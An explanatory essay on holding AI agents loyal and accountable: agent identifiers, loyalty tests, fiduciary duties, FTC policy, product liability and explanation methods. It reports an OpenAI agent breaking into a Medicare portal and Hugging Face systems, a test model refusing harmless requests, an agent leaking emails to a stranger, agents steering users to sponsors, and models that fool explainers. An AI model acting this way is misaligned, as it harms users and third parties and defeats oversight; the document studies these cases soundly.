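Access to records is useful only if someone examines them. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It viewed unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

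The agent was working for OpenAI, so the principal was also the company that built the model, and it had access to far more information than any consumer has. Yet OpenAI found the June intrusion only in mid-August, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It was then reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity because its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's records were good enough to show what the agent had done in June, but apparently nobody had checked them for such behaviour before the Hugging Face incident.

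OpenAI then took almost another month to warn Australia. It emailed a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, and attributed the delay since August to "validating and investigating the facts". It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. Services Australia, the agency concerned, alerted the country's cyber-security authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week later. The government's monitoring had also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

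The case also weakens the argument that APIs restrain agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told the agency its model got the server to execute commands through a public reporting interface, without an account or password. An interface restrains an agent only if it rejects everything its owner did not mean to allow. A bank has strong reasons to build its payment interface to that standard, but many public websites fall short of it, and a capable agent that visits enough of them may find the gaps.

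### Identifiers for agents

Services Australia might have reacted sooner if the requests reaching its server had carried OpenAI's name. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, including its requests to online services. A website could then recognise an AI agent's requests and filter them as they arrived or log them for later investigation. A unique identifier could link each action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

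*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. It compares these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of the same type. Instances need separate identifiers because, as Chan and colleagues point out, two copies of the same agent can have different users and behave differently.

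Chan and colleagues also propose linking agents to legal identities. A service would verify the identity of a person or company, then bind it to the agent or its actions, much as a registry connects a licence plate to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it for legal action. An agent's identifier could also carry certificates stating what data the agent collects, which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has.

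A principal could use the certificates to compare agents before choosing one, and the identifier to find the responsible companies after a failure. The identifier would help with dispersed knowledge, because a claimant must know whom to ask. But it does not reveal whether the agent steered a purchase, and a certificate is only as reliable as the body that issues it. Identifiers are also useful only if other parties recognise them, and anyone who handles a message may be able to remove the attached data. An agent that evades its restrictions might also evade a rule to identify itself, so the company's network would have to add the identifier to all outgoing traffic.

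### Testing agents for loyalty

Outsiders can examine an agent's loyalty more directly by giving it tasks in which a conflict of interest could affect the result. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, builds such a test around a written contract. Greenwood's survey of the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok found that none expressly accepted a duty of loyalty. The model contract therefore defines each duty as behaviour an outsider can observe. Loyalty, for example, means that no payment from a seller influences a recommendation without disclosure. A separate file sets out what the user has authorised, such as approved shops and a limit of $200 per transaction.

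The test puts these duties and limits into a model's system prompt and presents 47 requests. Seven automatic checks look for particular behaviour, and a second language model judges whether the whole answer meets expectations. The table gives the main results for GPT-4o mini in April 2026.

| What the test examined | Relevant scenarios | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity to confirm or correct a transaction | 47 | 47 |
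| Conflicts of interest | 3 | 3 |
| Respect for websites' machine-readable terms | 4 | 4 |
| Law placed above company policy | 3 | 3 |
| Fair dealing with another party's fiduciary | 1 | 1 |
| Overall judgement, consumer scenarios | 40 | 33 |
| Overall judgement, business scenarios | 7 | 7 |

The perfect score for confirmations is less impressive than it looks, because the check also passed answers that involved no transaction. In one, the user had only asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth.

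The conflict-of-interest result matters most for steering, and it rests on three scenarios. An agent that steered users half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of passing all three. One of the passes was also doubtful, because the model recommended televisions without clearly disclosing the affiliate relationship. An earlier version of the test was even more misleading, since it awarded passes on loyalty in scenarios that presented no conflict. Greenwood found and corrected that error.

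All seven failures in the overall judgement occurred because the model was too cautious. It declined to value the Honda and refused to recommend a restaurant because it treated limits on what it could buy as limits on what it could discuss. A prompt that lists many duties can therefore make an agent less useful without making it demonstrably more loyal.

Greenwood tested a prompted model, not a complete agent with tools and a memory, and acknowledges that the test does not cover hidden instructions on web pages, long tasks or incentives from training. A more important limitation for commercial agents is that the tester wrote the system prompt, whereas a provider writes its own and may include instructions that the tester never sees.

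An outsider can get round this by buying through the finished product as an ordinary customer. A single overpriced item could be an honest mistake, so testers would need enough purchases to see whether the errors kept favouring the same partners. They would also need accounts that the provider could not recognise and treat better than others. Cheong and colleagues want independent testing protocols because a provider that tests its own agent can be selective. The principal gets evidence about the agent's loyalty from these tests without any account of the model's reasoning, but someone has to organise and pay for the tests.

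### Agents that users run themselves

By setting up their own agent, a user can also avoid some of the companies whose instructions might conflict with theirs. They can then write the agent's standing instructions, choose its tools and keep its logs. OpenClaw, an agent program that runs on the user's own computer, can operate the user's email and browser and run any command that the user could type. It had 2 million weekly users before OpenAI bought it, according to Desai and Riedl.

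This does not necessarily free the user from the model's provider. OpenClaw works with Claude or another model the user chooses, and if a company hosts that model, the company still controls its weights and filters. A user can avoid this by running an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody else can then change the model or add a sales instruction to its prompt. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the open model Qwen 3 Next usually recommended the sponsored flight, but its prompt contained a hint about sponsors that a user running the model would have no reason to include.

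The weights remain unreadable, so the user cannot rule out preferences the model acquired in training. Shops still decide how to order their listings. Strangers can still send the agent instructions, and the user now has to guard against them without a provider's help. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other sensitive data after someone other than its owner presented a request as urgent. In another case, someone gained administrator access by copying a display name. Desai and Riedl note that malicious users set off all the malicious behaviour in these case studies, but this does little to reassure an owner who cannot keep such users out.

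A user who runs an agent alone may also have no company to hold responsible when it fails, whereas the Air Canada customer could hold the airline responsible. The arrangement suits a firm with its own technical staff much better than it suits the parent.

### Models simple enough to read

Some systems need no separate explanation because people can follow the model itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues for using such systems. Like Edwards and Veale, Rudin points out that no readable explanation of an opaque model can match the model in every case.

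One of her example models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules were about as accurate as the proprietary COMPAS program on data from Florida. A defendant can apply them without help, and can object at once that they treat men and women differently.

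Rudin's approach suits scoring because a score usually depends on a modest number of meaningful inputs, such as age or income, and developers can compare the score with what later happened. She argued that simple models often match complex ones on such data. A language-model agent must interpret requests in ordinary language, read web pages that nobody anticipated and choose among countless possible actions. No short list of rules is known to do this, and a language model does it with billions of numbers that have no individual meaning a person could read.

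A developer can still use a simple model for the step that matters most. The language model could collect the available flights, and a formula that the parent can see could rank them:

score = price + value of an hour × hours of travel.

The flight with the lowest score ranks first. Suppose one flight costs $300 and takes six hours, while another costs $380 and takes three. If the parent values an hour at $20, the scores are $420 and $440, so the slower flight ranks first. At $30 an hour, the scores are $480 and $470, so the faster flight ranks first. The parent can change the value of an hour and recalculate, and a commission cannot affect the ranking unless someone adds it to the formula. But the language model selects the flights that go into the formula, and a cheaper flight that it leaves out gets no score.

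## Loyalty duties, regulatory disclosure and liability as legal alternatives

The law could give someone the incentive and the power to stop a developer from leaving cheaper flights off the parent's list, without requiring anyone to explain the model. Legislators or courts could require the companies behind the agent to be loyal to its users, and regulators could collect evidence of how the system performs across all users. Courts could also require less proof before making companies pay for harm.

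### Making providers owe loyalty

Jack Balkin, an American constitutional scholar, proposed in the mid-2010s that companies such as Google and Facebook should be "information fiduciaries". Their users hand over sensitive information, depend on the service and cannot see how it works inside, much like doctors' patients and lawyers' clients. Balkin therefore wanted the companies to owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. In 2016 he and Jonathan Zittrain gave an example that anticipates the steered agent. They wrote that a map service should not tell a driver that the best route goes past a pancake restaurant just because the restaurant paid the service $20.

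Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known critique of a duty of loyalty to users in 2019. Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. Facebook and Google were both Delaware companies, whose directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen doubted that these directors could also be loyal to users whose attention the company sells to advertisers. Doctors face occasional conflicts of interest, but a platform that depends on targeted advertising faces a constant one. The new duty would threaten the platform's whole business if courts took it seriously, and would change very little otherwise. Khan and Pozen also feared that the proposal would draw support away from stronger measures, such as limiting the companies' market power.

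Balkin replied that directors owe shareholders only what the company can lawfully earn, so a legal duty to users would come first. This resolves the legal conflict better than the commercial one, because a company whose income depends on steering users will argue for the narrowest reading of its duty to them.

The commercial conflict may be easier to solve for agents than for advertising platforms. Suppose the shop selling the $185 record player pays the provider a 5 per cent commission, or $9.25. The user loses $35, most of which goes to the shop. If the agent steers one purchase in five this way, the provider earns an average of $1.85 per purchase and the user loses $7. Both would be better off if the user paid $3 per purchase for an agent that took no commissions. Users have little reason to pay that today, because they cannot tell a loyal agent from one whose provider only claims it is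 loyal. An enforceable duty of loyalty would make that claim more believable.

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that Balkin and Zittrain had the right idea but applied it to the wrong companies. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation and a vulnerability that comes from trust. Someone scrolling through a social network has not asked it to do anything in particular, but a parent who asks an agent to book a flight has given it a purpose and the power to spend money, and trusts it to choose well. Companies encourage such trust when they market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions.

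Marks would decide whether a duty of loyalty applies by looking at how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. The duty would forbid kickbacks and self-dealing, and it would fall on the company that provides the system to the user. The company could not avoid the duty through its standard terms. This condition is important because Greenwood found that the consumer terms of four leading assistants did not expressly accept a duty of loyalty.

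Marks thinks courts can start imposing a duty of loyalty now, because they have long recognised new fiduciary relationships by looking at the facts. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, expect that legislation will be necessary. They think the common law is unlikely to impose the duty on AI companies, because an agency relationship requires the principal to exercise direct control over the agent's actions. So the less control users have over an AI agent, the weaker their claim that anyone owes them an agent's loyalty. Marks avoids this difficulty by relying on the wider law of fiduciaries, in which trust and dependence can be enough, as when a patient relies on a surgeon without directing the operation.

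A British decision suggests that courts may be more reluctant to recognise fiduciary duties than Marks hopes. UK car dealers commonly arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders, often telling customers little or nothing about the commissions. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that the dealers owed their customers no fiduciary duty, because a dealer arranging finance was pursuing its own interest in selling the car. One customer still recovered the commission under a consumer credit statute, partly because it amounted to 55 per cent of the total charge for credit. A shop whose AI agent sells the shop's own goods could make the same argument as the dealers. The argument would be weaker for a company that had advertised its agent as a personal assistant that works for the user.

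Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty by statute. It would bind both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent to users, whenever the agent acts with a user's delegated authority. They would have to disclose referral fees and any other commercial relationship that could influence the agent. They could not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's express approval before the agent took certain high-stakes actions.

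The rule against steering adds the most, because Genasci Smith and colleagues do not believe disclosure is enough. Disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to, and an agent's user may never see the options the agent rejected. Their example is Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon introduced in May 2026 and which draws on a customer's whole shopping history. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether its recommendations prioritize the customer or Amazon's margins.

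The proposal is deliberately narrow. Its model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, under which a firm is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. This is a good answer to Khan and Pozen's point about divided loyalty, but the first version of the law would not cover the parent or the record-player buyer. Even under a wider version, the provider could argue that buying a working record player within the budget had not "materially" undermined anyone's interests.

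In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers of AI agents to register with the FTC and prohibit agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment. It was still a discussion draft in August, and Genasci Smith and colleagues considered its future uncertain.

### Finding a breach without seeing inside the model

Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce the duty, because users rarely notice steering and lose too little from it to sue.

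A claimant who does suspect something has an easier task under fiduciary law than under a right to an explanation, because nobody has to show why the agent chose as it did. The firm Cedar Capital negotiated the purchase of the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel for a group of investors, who paid €211.5 million. Cedar had arranged to receive €10 million from the seller without properly telling the investors. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the investors. They did not have to prove that Cedar had bargained less hard because of it, or that an honest negotiator would have got a lower price. A user suing the company behind an AI agent on the same principle would need the commission agreement and a record of the payment, but would not need to know how the model works.

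A company might object that it cannot promise loyalty from a system it does not fully understand. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that if opacity really prevents a company from ensuring that its agent acts in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy the agent. This argument is convincing for commissions, which the company has agreed to and can refuse. It is less convincing for preferences that a model picks up in training and that nobody pays for, such as recommending famous brands. *AI loyalty*, an earlier paper, treats loyalty as a matter of degree that depends partly on how far designers minimise conflicts of interest and make them transparent. That approach suits accidental preferences better than a finding of betrayal does, although it would be hard to enforce in court.

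Somebody also has to go looking for the commission agreement. If a provider has a one-in-twenty chance of discovery and only has to hand over its commissions when caught, it will keep 95 per cent of them on average. To remove the profit, the law would need

penalty ≥ gain ÷ probability of discovery.

If the agent steers one in five of 100,000 purchases, the commissions in the example come to $185,000. With a one-in-twenty chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be $3.7 million for the expected penalty to equal that sum. If better investigation raised the chance to one in two, $370,000 would be enough. A strict duty without investigators may therefore deter less than a milder one that someone actively enforces.

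Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that companies report adverse incidents to the FTC, including financial damage and major, harmful departures from a user's instructions. One of their examples is an agent that books a costly partner hotel. Companies would probably report that an agent deleted a user's inbox, because the user has already noticed. They would be much slower to report profitable steering that nobody has noticed, because they would have to admit to it.

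### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed objectives

American law already forbids some hidden steering, at least in principle. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC can demand documents from the companies it investigates. Its endorsement guidelines also call for disclosing connections that might materially affect an endorsement's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should in theory apply to agents, but nobody yet knows whether or how regulators will enforce them.

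In July 2026 the FTC proposed a more direct approach in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was open for public comment until 31 July. The statement deals with AI systems that pursue objectives their users do not know about. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate, objective and useful answers. A company may therefore deceive its customers if it intentionally designs a system to pursue something else without telling them. Mistakes that result from the limits of the technology generally do not count as deception.

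Commercial steering fits this reasoning closely. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes the statement's concern about "objectives other than those that consumers ask for or expect", and interprets this as applying regardless of the developer's motive. When the parent asks for the cheapest flight and the system prompt favours partner airlines, the agent has an objective that the parent did not ask for. The prompt would also be good evidence that the developer acted deliberately. The statement also cites one AI developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without further checking over 90 per cent of the time, which helps to explain why users would not notice the steering.

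But the FTC wrote the proposal with politics in mind. Its announcement (FTC, 2026) focused on undisclosed ideological objectives and on Colorado's AI law, which the agency said appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output. The announcement did not mention commissions, so it is uncertain whether the agency would use the same theory against a sponsored flight, even though the proposal's wording would allow it.

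A company could avoid liability by telling users that it was steering them. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the disclosure would have to "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and the notice would have to be more prominent and persistent the more it contradicted what users expected. Few shopping assistants would sell well with such a notice on every recommendation, so the rule might discourage steering indirectly. Yet a provider that displayed the notice could keep steering users, which a duty of loyalty would forbid. "Sponsored" labels also made no significant difference in the e-book experiment.

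Civil liberties groups want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argue that complying with a state AI law is not deceptive, and that only Congress can displace such laws. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. These are serious objections to policing a model's account of history or politics, but they have much less force against a rule on hidden payments, because an agency can establish that an airline paid for preference without ruling on disputed questions of fact.

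The statement would have limited legal weight even in final form. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency issues. The FTC has also been retreating from some AI cases. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* points to the agency's decision to set aside an earlier order against the AI company Rytr, but adds that the FTC continues to pursue companies over allegedly deceptive claims about their AI products. A false promise of impartial shopping advice would fall into that category.

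### Error rates as a trigger for disclosure

A regulator that can demand documents still has to decide whose to demand. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose basing that decision on the pattern of mistakes a system makes.

Despite the title, the agent in their article is the organisation that designs or uses an algorithm to make decisions about people, such as an employer or a public authority, rather than the software. The principal is the public. Through law, the public imposes duties on an employer that screens job applicants, including the duty not to discriminate, but the employer knows far more than the public about how well it performs them. It can save money with a crude screening program, harming the people it wrongly rejects, and keep the program secret so that nobody finds out.

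Organisations usually defend such secrecy by saying that applicants would game the system or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that either claim may be true but would not rely on the organisation's assertion alone. They argue that gaming is a serious risk only when the program relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the organisation wants to know, applicants can change that stand-in and find it worthwhile to do so, and the change improves their score without making them better qualified. Applicants cannot change their age, for example, and those who take a course in software that the job requires become better candidates. Secrecy from competitors benefits society only if the developer could not otherwise recover its investment, and a developer with a long exclusive contract often can recover it without secrecy.

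Cofone and Strandburg would start with error profiles, and would make their disclosure mandatory for systems in which society has a significant interest. An error profile shows how often a system wrongly denies people a benefit and how often it wrongly grants one, with separate figures for different groups. It reveals no code and gives applicants no hint about how to cheat.

### How a dispute over a hiring program might go

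Suppose 1,000 people apply to a retailer that uses a program to decide whom to interview. Reviewers then examine the applications carefully and judge who was qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 12 | 60 |
| Unqualified applicants invited | 12 | 10 |
| Mistakes as a share of all applicants | 3% | 35% |
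| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 3% | 60% |

The program is wrong about 94 of 1,000 applicants, so the retailer could truthfully advertise it as more than 90 per cent accurate, even though it rejects most of the qualified people in group B.

A rejected applicant from group B asks how the program works, and the retailer refuses, citing trade secrecy. Under Cofone and Strandburg's scheme, she would already have the published error rates. A disparity this large would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure. The retailer would then have to explain the disparity, whereas without the presumption she would have to show a fault in a program she had never seen.

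The retailer might reply that the reviewers misjudged who was qualified, or that a more accurate program would cost more than the mistakes do. Cofone and Strandburg accept that better decisions are not always worth their cost, but the retailer would struggle to rely on that argument when one group bears most of the mistakes.

If the explanation failed, a court or regulator could order disclosure in stages. The applicant might first learn what sort of data the program was trained on and what it was meant to predict. If it was trained on the retailer's own past hires, as Amazon's abandoned program was, that might be enough of an explanation. The retailer might object that naming the factors would invite gaming, and the regulator could test that claim one factor at a time. The list of keywords might stay confidential because anyone can add a keyword to a CV, but the regulator might disclose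 that a professional licence counts, since a licence is much harder to fake. If anyone still needed the source code, only the regulator would see it.

The applicant would have evidence for a discrimination claim, but she might not know whether she was one of the 60 qualified people the program rejected. The scheme prioritizes finding out whether the program works badly for a group, which is possible even when nobody can explain individual decisions.

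But it depends on someone knowing the right answers. A lender knows which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, checking past decisions against later events, or using the data developers used to test the model. They accept that the results will be approximate. An organisation that picked its own sample and definition of a correct decision could make its program look better than it is, so the regulator would have to set both, or at least check them.

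Cofone and Strandburg say that their framework also covers AI agents that carry out consequential decisions, although such agents need to be assessed by other measures, such as systematic bias in one direction. Suppose a person delegates purchases to a shopping agent, and it misses the cheapest shop in 4 per cent of purchases when that shop is the provider's partner and in 24 per cent when it is not. A careless but unbiased agent should miss both kinds of shop about equally often. The gap of 20 percentage points could trigger a presumption that the provider must hand over its system prompt and commission agreements. The provider would have the chance to prove an innocent explanation, for example that its partners' websites are easier for the agent to read.

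The provider could calculate that gap from its logs, and a regulator could calculate it from test purchases. Legislators would first have to decide that steered purchases matter enough to regulate. The private decisions that Cofone and Strandburg discuss concern jobs, housing, education and credit, where the law already imposes duties on firms for the public's benefit. No comparable duty requires a company's agent to find its user the best price.

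### Product liability and the burden of proof

A user whose agent has caused visible damage needs compensation more than statistics. The EU's revised product liability rules, Directive 2024/2853, treat software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without showing that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must adopt the rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there may have to wait, because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies.

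The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would be very hard when the product is a language model, but the directive makes it easier. Suppose a consumer tells an agent to sort the family's photographs into folders, and the agent deletes them. Lost data counts as damage if the owner did not use it for professional purposes. The owner can make the claim plausible by showing the court the instruction and the empty folder. The court can then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as logs and test reports. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

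If the provider does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect when an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage, which may well describe an agent that deletes what it was supposed to sort. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure because of the technology's complexity, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can ask the court to presume it. The directive's preamble adds that the claimant need not explain the AI system's characteristics to establish this difficulty. The provider can rebut all these presumptions.

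For the harms it covers, the directive shifts much of the burden of opacity to the provider. The consumer can win without learning why the agent deleted the photographs, and a provider that cannot work out what happened will struggle to rebut the presumption. The maker of a defective component can also be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the consumer can recover the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. This helps considerably when a trainer, a host and a developer blame one another.

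A provider that kept no logs has not clearly failed to comply with the disclosure order, so the consumer would have to rely on the other presumptions.

The record-player buyer cannot claim under the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not financial loss alone. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and overcharging by $35 does not make a record player unsafe. Firms cannot claim under the directive either. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in a wider range of fault-based claims, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

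### Agents without intentions, and employers without control

Claims based on fault often depend on what someone knew or intended. A court can question a broker accused of cheating a client, and can infer the broker's intent from emails and conduct. Ian Ayres and Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". Courts would apply objective standards, asking whether the system behaved as carefully as the law requires, and would hold the people and companies that design and use it responsible if it did not. A company should not be held to a lower standard because it has replaced an employee with software. Marks notes, in summarising their view, that the objective standard can be a fiduciary one where an AI system does a fiduciary's work.

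A court following Ayres and Balkin could ask whether a reasonable travel agent, given the same instructions as the parent's AI agent, would have booked the sponsoring airline's flight, and compare the booking with the flights available at the time. It would not need to know whether the AI agent "wanted" to favour the sponsor, and any explanation the model produced of its reasoning would matter much less.

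It is hard to say what a reasonable agent would do, because AI agents do not yet have professional customs that a court can consult, as human travel agents do. A standard based on human effort could let a provider off too lightly, because a careful person shopping for a $200 record player might look at three websites, while software can look at thirty in about the same time. Marks also objects that Ayres and Balkin assume some AI systems deserve fiduciary treatment without working out when. He tries to determine when they do with a test of marketing, design, self-presentation and reliance.

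Employers' liability for their employees, a seemingly simpler model, does not fit AI agents. Under American agency law, an employer must compensate people whom an employee wrongfully harms in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The rule assumes that the employer has the right to control how the employee works. Cheong and colleagues explain why that assumption fails for AI agents. Courts can break human agency down into pairs of one principal and one agent, even when it involves large organisations and several intermediaries. They cannot do this with the many parties behind an AI agent, none of which occupies the employer's position alone.

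The user looks most like an employer, because the user sets the task and expects to benefit from it. But if the parent's agent damaged an airline's website while searching for flights, this rule would make the parent liable, even though the parent could neither see the system prompt nor change the model. The developer has more control over how the agent works but does not choose its tasks, and the trainer may not know of the developer's customers or the airline. A court would also have to find that the software had committed a wrong for which someone else could be liable. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards could help a court make that finding, but not decide who the employer is.

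Even a perfect substitute for the employer would not help the record-player buyer, because employers' liability protects outsiders whom an employee injures, and the buyer is the person the agent was supposed to serve.

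## Whether explanations match what drove the system's behaviour

A court that compares an AI agent's booking with what a reasonable travel agent would have done does not need to know how the software chose the flight. But a right to an explanation entitles people to an account of that choice, which is of little use if it is false. Critics of the right doubt that anyone can explain a complex model accurately, while its defenders think current methods tell people enough to challenge a decision. The evidence on accuracy depends on the kind of system. Lenders can test a scoring model mathematically by varying its inputs and recording how the score changes, whereas an AI agent's explanation is usually text written by its own language model.

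### Dividing a score among its causes

Feature attribution gives each feature, meaning each input to a model, a share of the credit or blame for one result. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who contribute different amounts in different combinations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a feature's share, its Shapley value, as its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the features could arrive. For n features, the value of feature i is

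φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the average score when the method keeps the applicant's values for the features in S and fills in the rest from a reference group of other people.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and postcode, gives an applicant a score of 0.35, and refuses anyone below 0.50. The lender could compare her with group A or with group B, which has the same mix of postcodes but lower incomes.

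| What the method knows about her | Average score with group A | Average score with group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Postcode only | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Income and postcode | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Two features can arrive in only two orders, so each order has a weight of one half. With group A, her income raises the average from 0.50 to 0.60 if it comes first, and from 0.30 to 0.35 if it comes after her postcode. The two contributions are

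income: ½ × (0.10 + 0.05) = +0.075

postcode: ½ × (−0.20 − 0.25) = −0.225.

They add up to −0.15, which is the gap between the group's average and her score. With group B, they are

income: ½ × (0.30 + 0.15) = +0.225

postcode: ½ × (−0.10 − 0.25) = −0.175.

The model, the applicant and her score are the same in both calculations, but the leading factor differs. A lender using group A would tell her that her postcode mattered most and counted against her. A lender using group B would tell her that her income mattered most and counted in her favour, and that she had scored slightly above average, even though it was refusing her application.

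Both calculations are correct. The first explains why she scored lower than people in group A, and the second why she scored higher than people in group B. Checking the arithmetic cannot show which comparison the lender should have made. Bordt and colleagues feared that a lender would exploit this freedom to choose when its interests are opposed to the applicant's. In its draft, the Dutch regulator asks for the weight of each factor in a person's case, but a factor has no single weight until someone chooses the comparison. A rule that fixed the reference group, or at least made the lender name it, would remove much of the ambiguity.

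The averages also hide how the features interact. With group A, her income contributes 0.10 when the method leaves out her postcode and 0.05 when it includes it. The method reports only the average of the two, 0.075.

Real models have many more features, and 20 features form over a million combinations. SHAP has an exact shortcut for models built from decision trees, but for many others it has to estimate the values from samples. The results can also be unstable. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) cites work by Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola in which tiny changes to the input produced very different explanations without changing the prediction. An applicant could therefore get a different explanation by changing a detail that didn't affect her result.

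The same article objects that a person who challenges one of these explanations is challenging an approximation, not the model. This is a fair description of LIME, another common method, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's scores for imaginary people similar to the applicant. It is less fair to SHAP when the software calculates the values exactly from the model. The article also argues that explanation rights offer weak guarantees because they do not require explanations to be faithful. That is hard to maintain for the GDPR because the Court of Justice of the European Union held in CK's case that the controller must describe what it "actually applied", although the Court did not say how anyone should check the description.

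A determined company could defeat some checks, since Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that SHAP and LIME can both be fooled. Both methods work by feeding the model data about invented applicants, who often differ from real ones in ways that software can detect. Slack and colleagues built models that detected this invented data and produced fair decisions only in response to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that an explanation offered as proof of fairness may prove only that somebody generated one. This supports Bordt and colleagues' advice to test a lender's decisions directly.

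### Several true answers to the same question

For credit profiles, the Court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation, a method Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2018. It does not divide up responsibility for the result, and the company can use it without revealing the model.

A lender might award 2 points for every €1,000 of income and 10 for every year in the current job, and require 100 points for a loan. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has been in her job for one year would have 70 points. She would qualify if she earned €45,000, if she had been in her job for four years, or if she earned €40,000 and had been there for two years. All three statements are true, and the lender could give her any of them as an explanation.

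The original proposal asked for the closest alternative, but which one is closest depends on how the lender measures distance. If one more year in the job counts as a change of €3,000, the three extra years come to €9,000, less than the €15,000 of extra income, so the lender should tell her about her job. If a year counts as €10,000, the three years come to €30,000, so the lender should tell her about her income. Whatever the measure, most software now in use searches for a close alternative and does not guarantee the closest one.

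An advantage of counterfactuals over attributions is that anyone with access to the model can check them. The lender enters the new income, leaves everything else alone, and sees whether the decision changes. But passing this check shows only that the statement about the input and the output is true. The counterfactual may not reflect how the model works inside, or mention what the recipient most wants to know. An AI agent could truthfully tell the parent that it would have booked the other flight if that flight had landed an hour earlier, whether or not the developer had told the agent to favour the airline.

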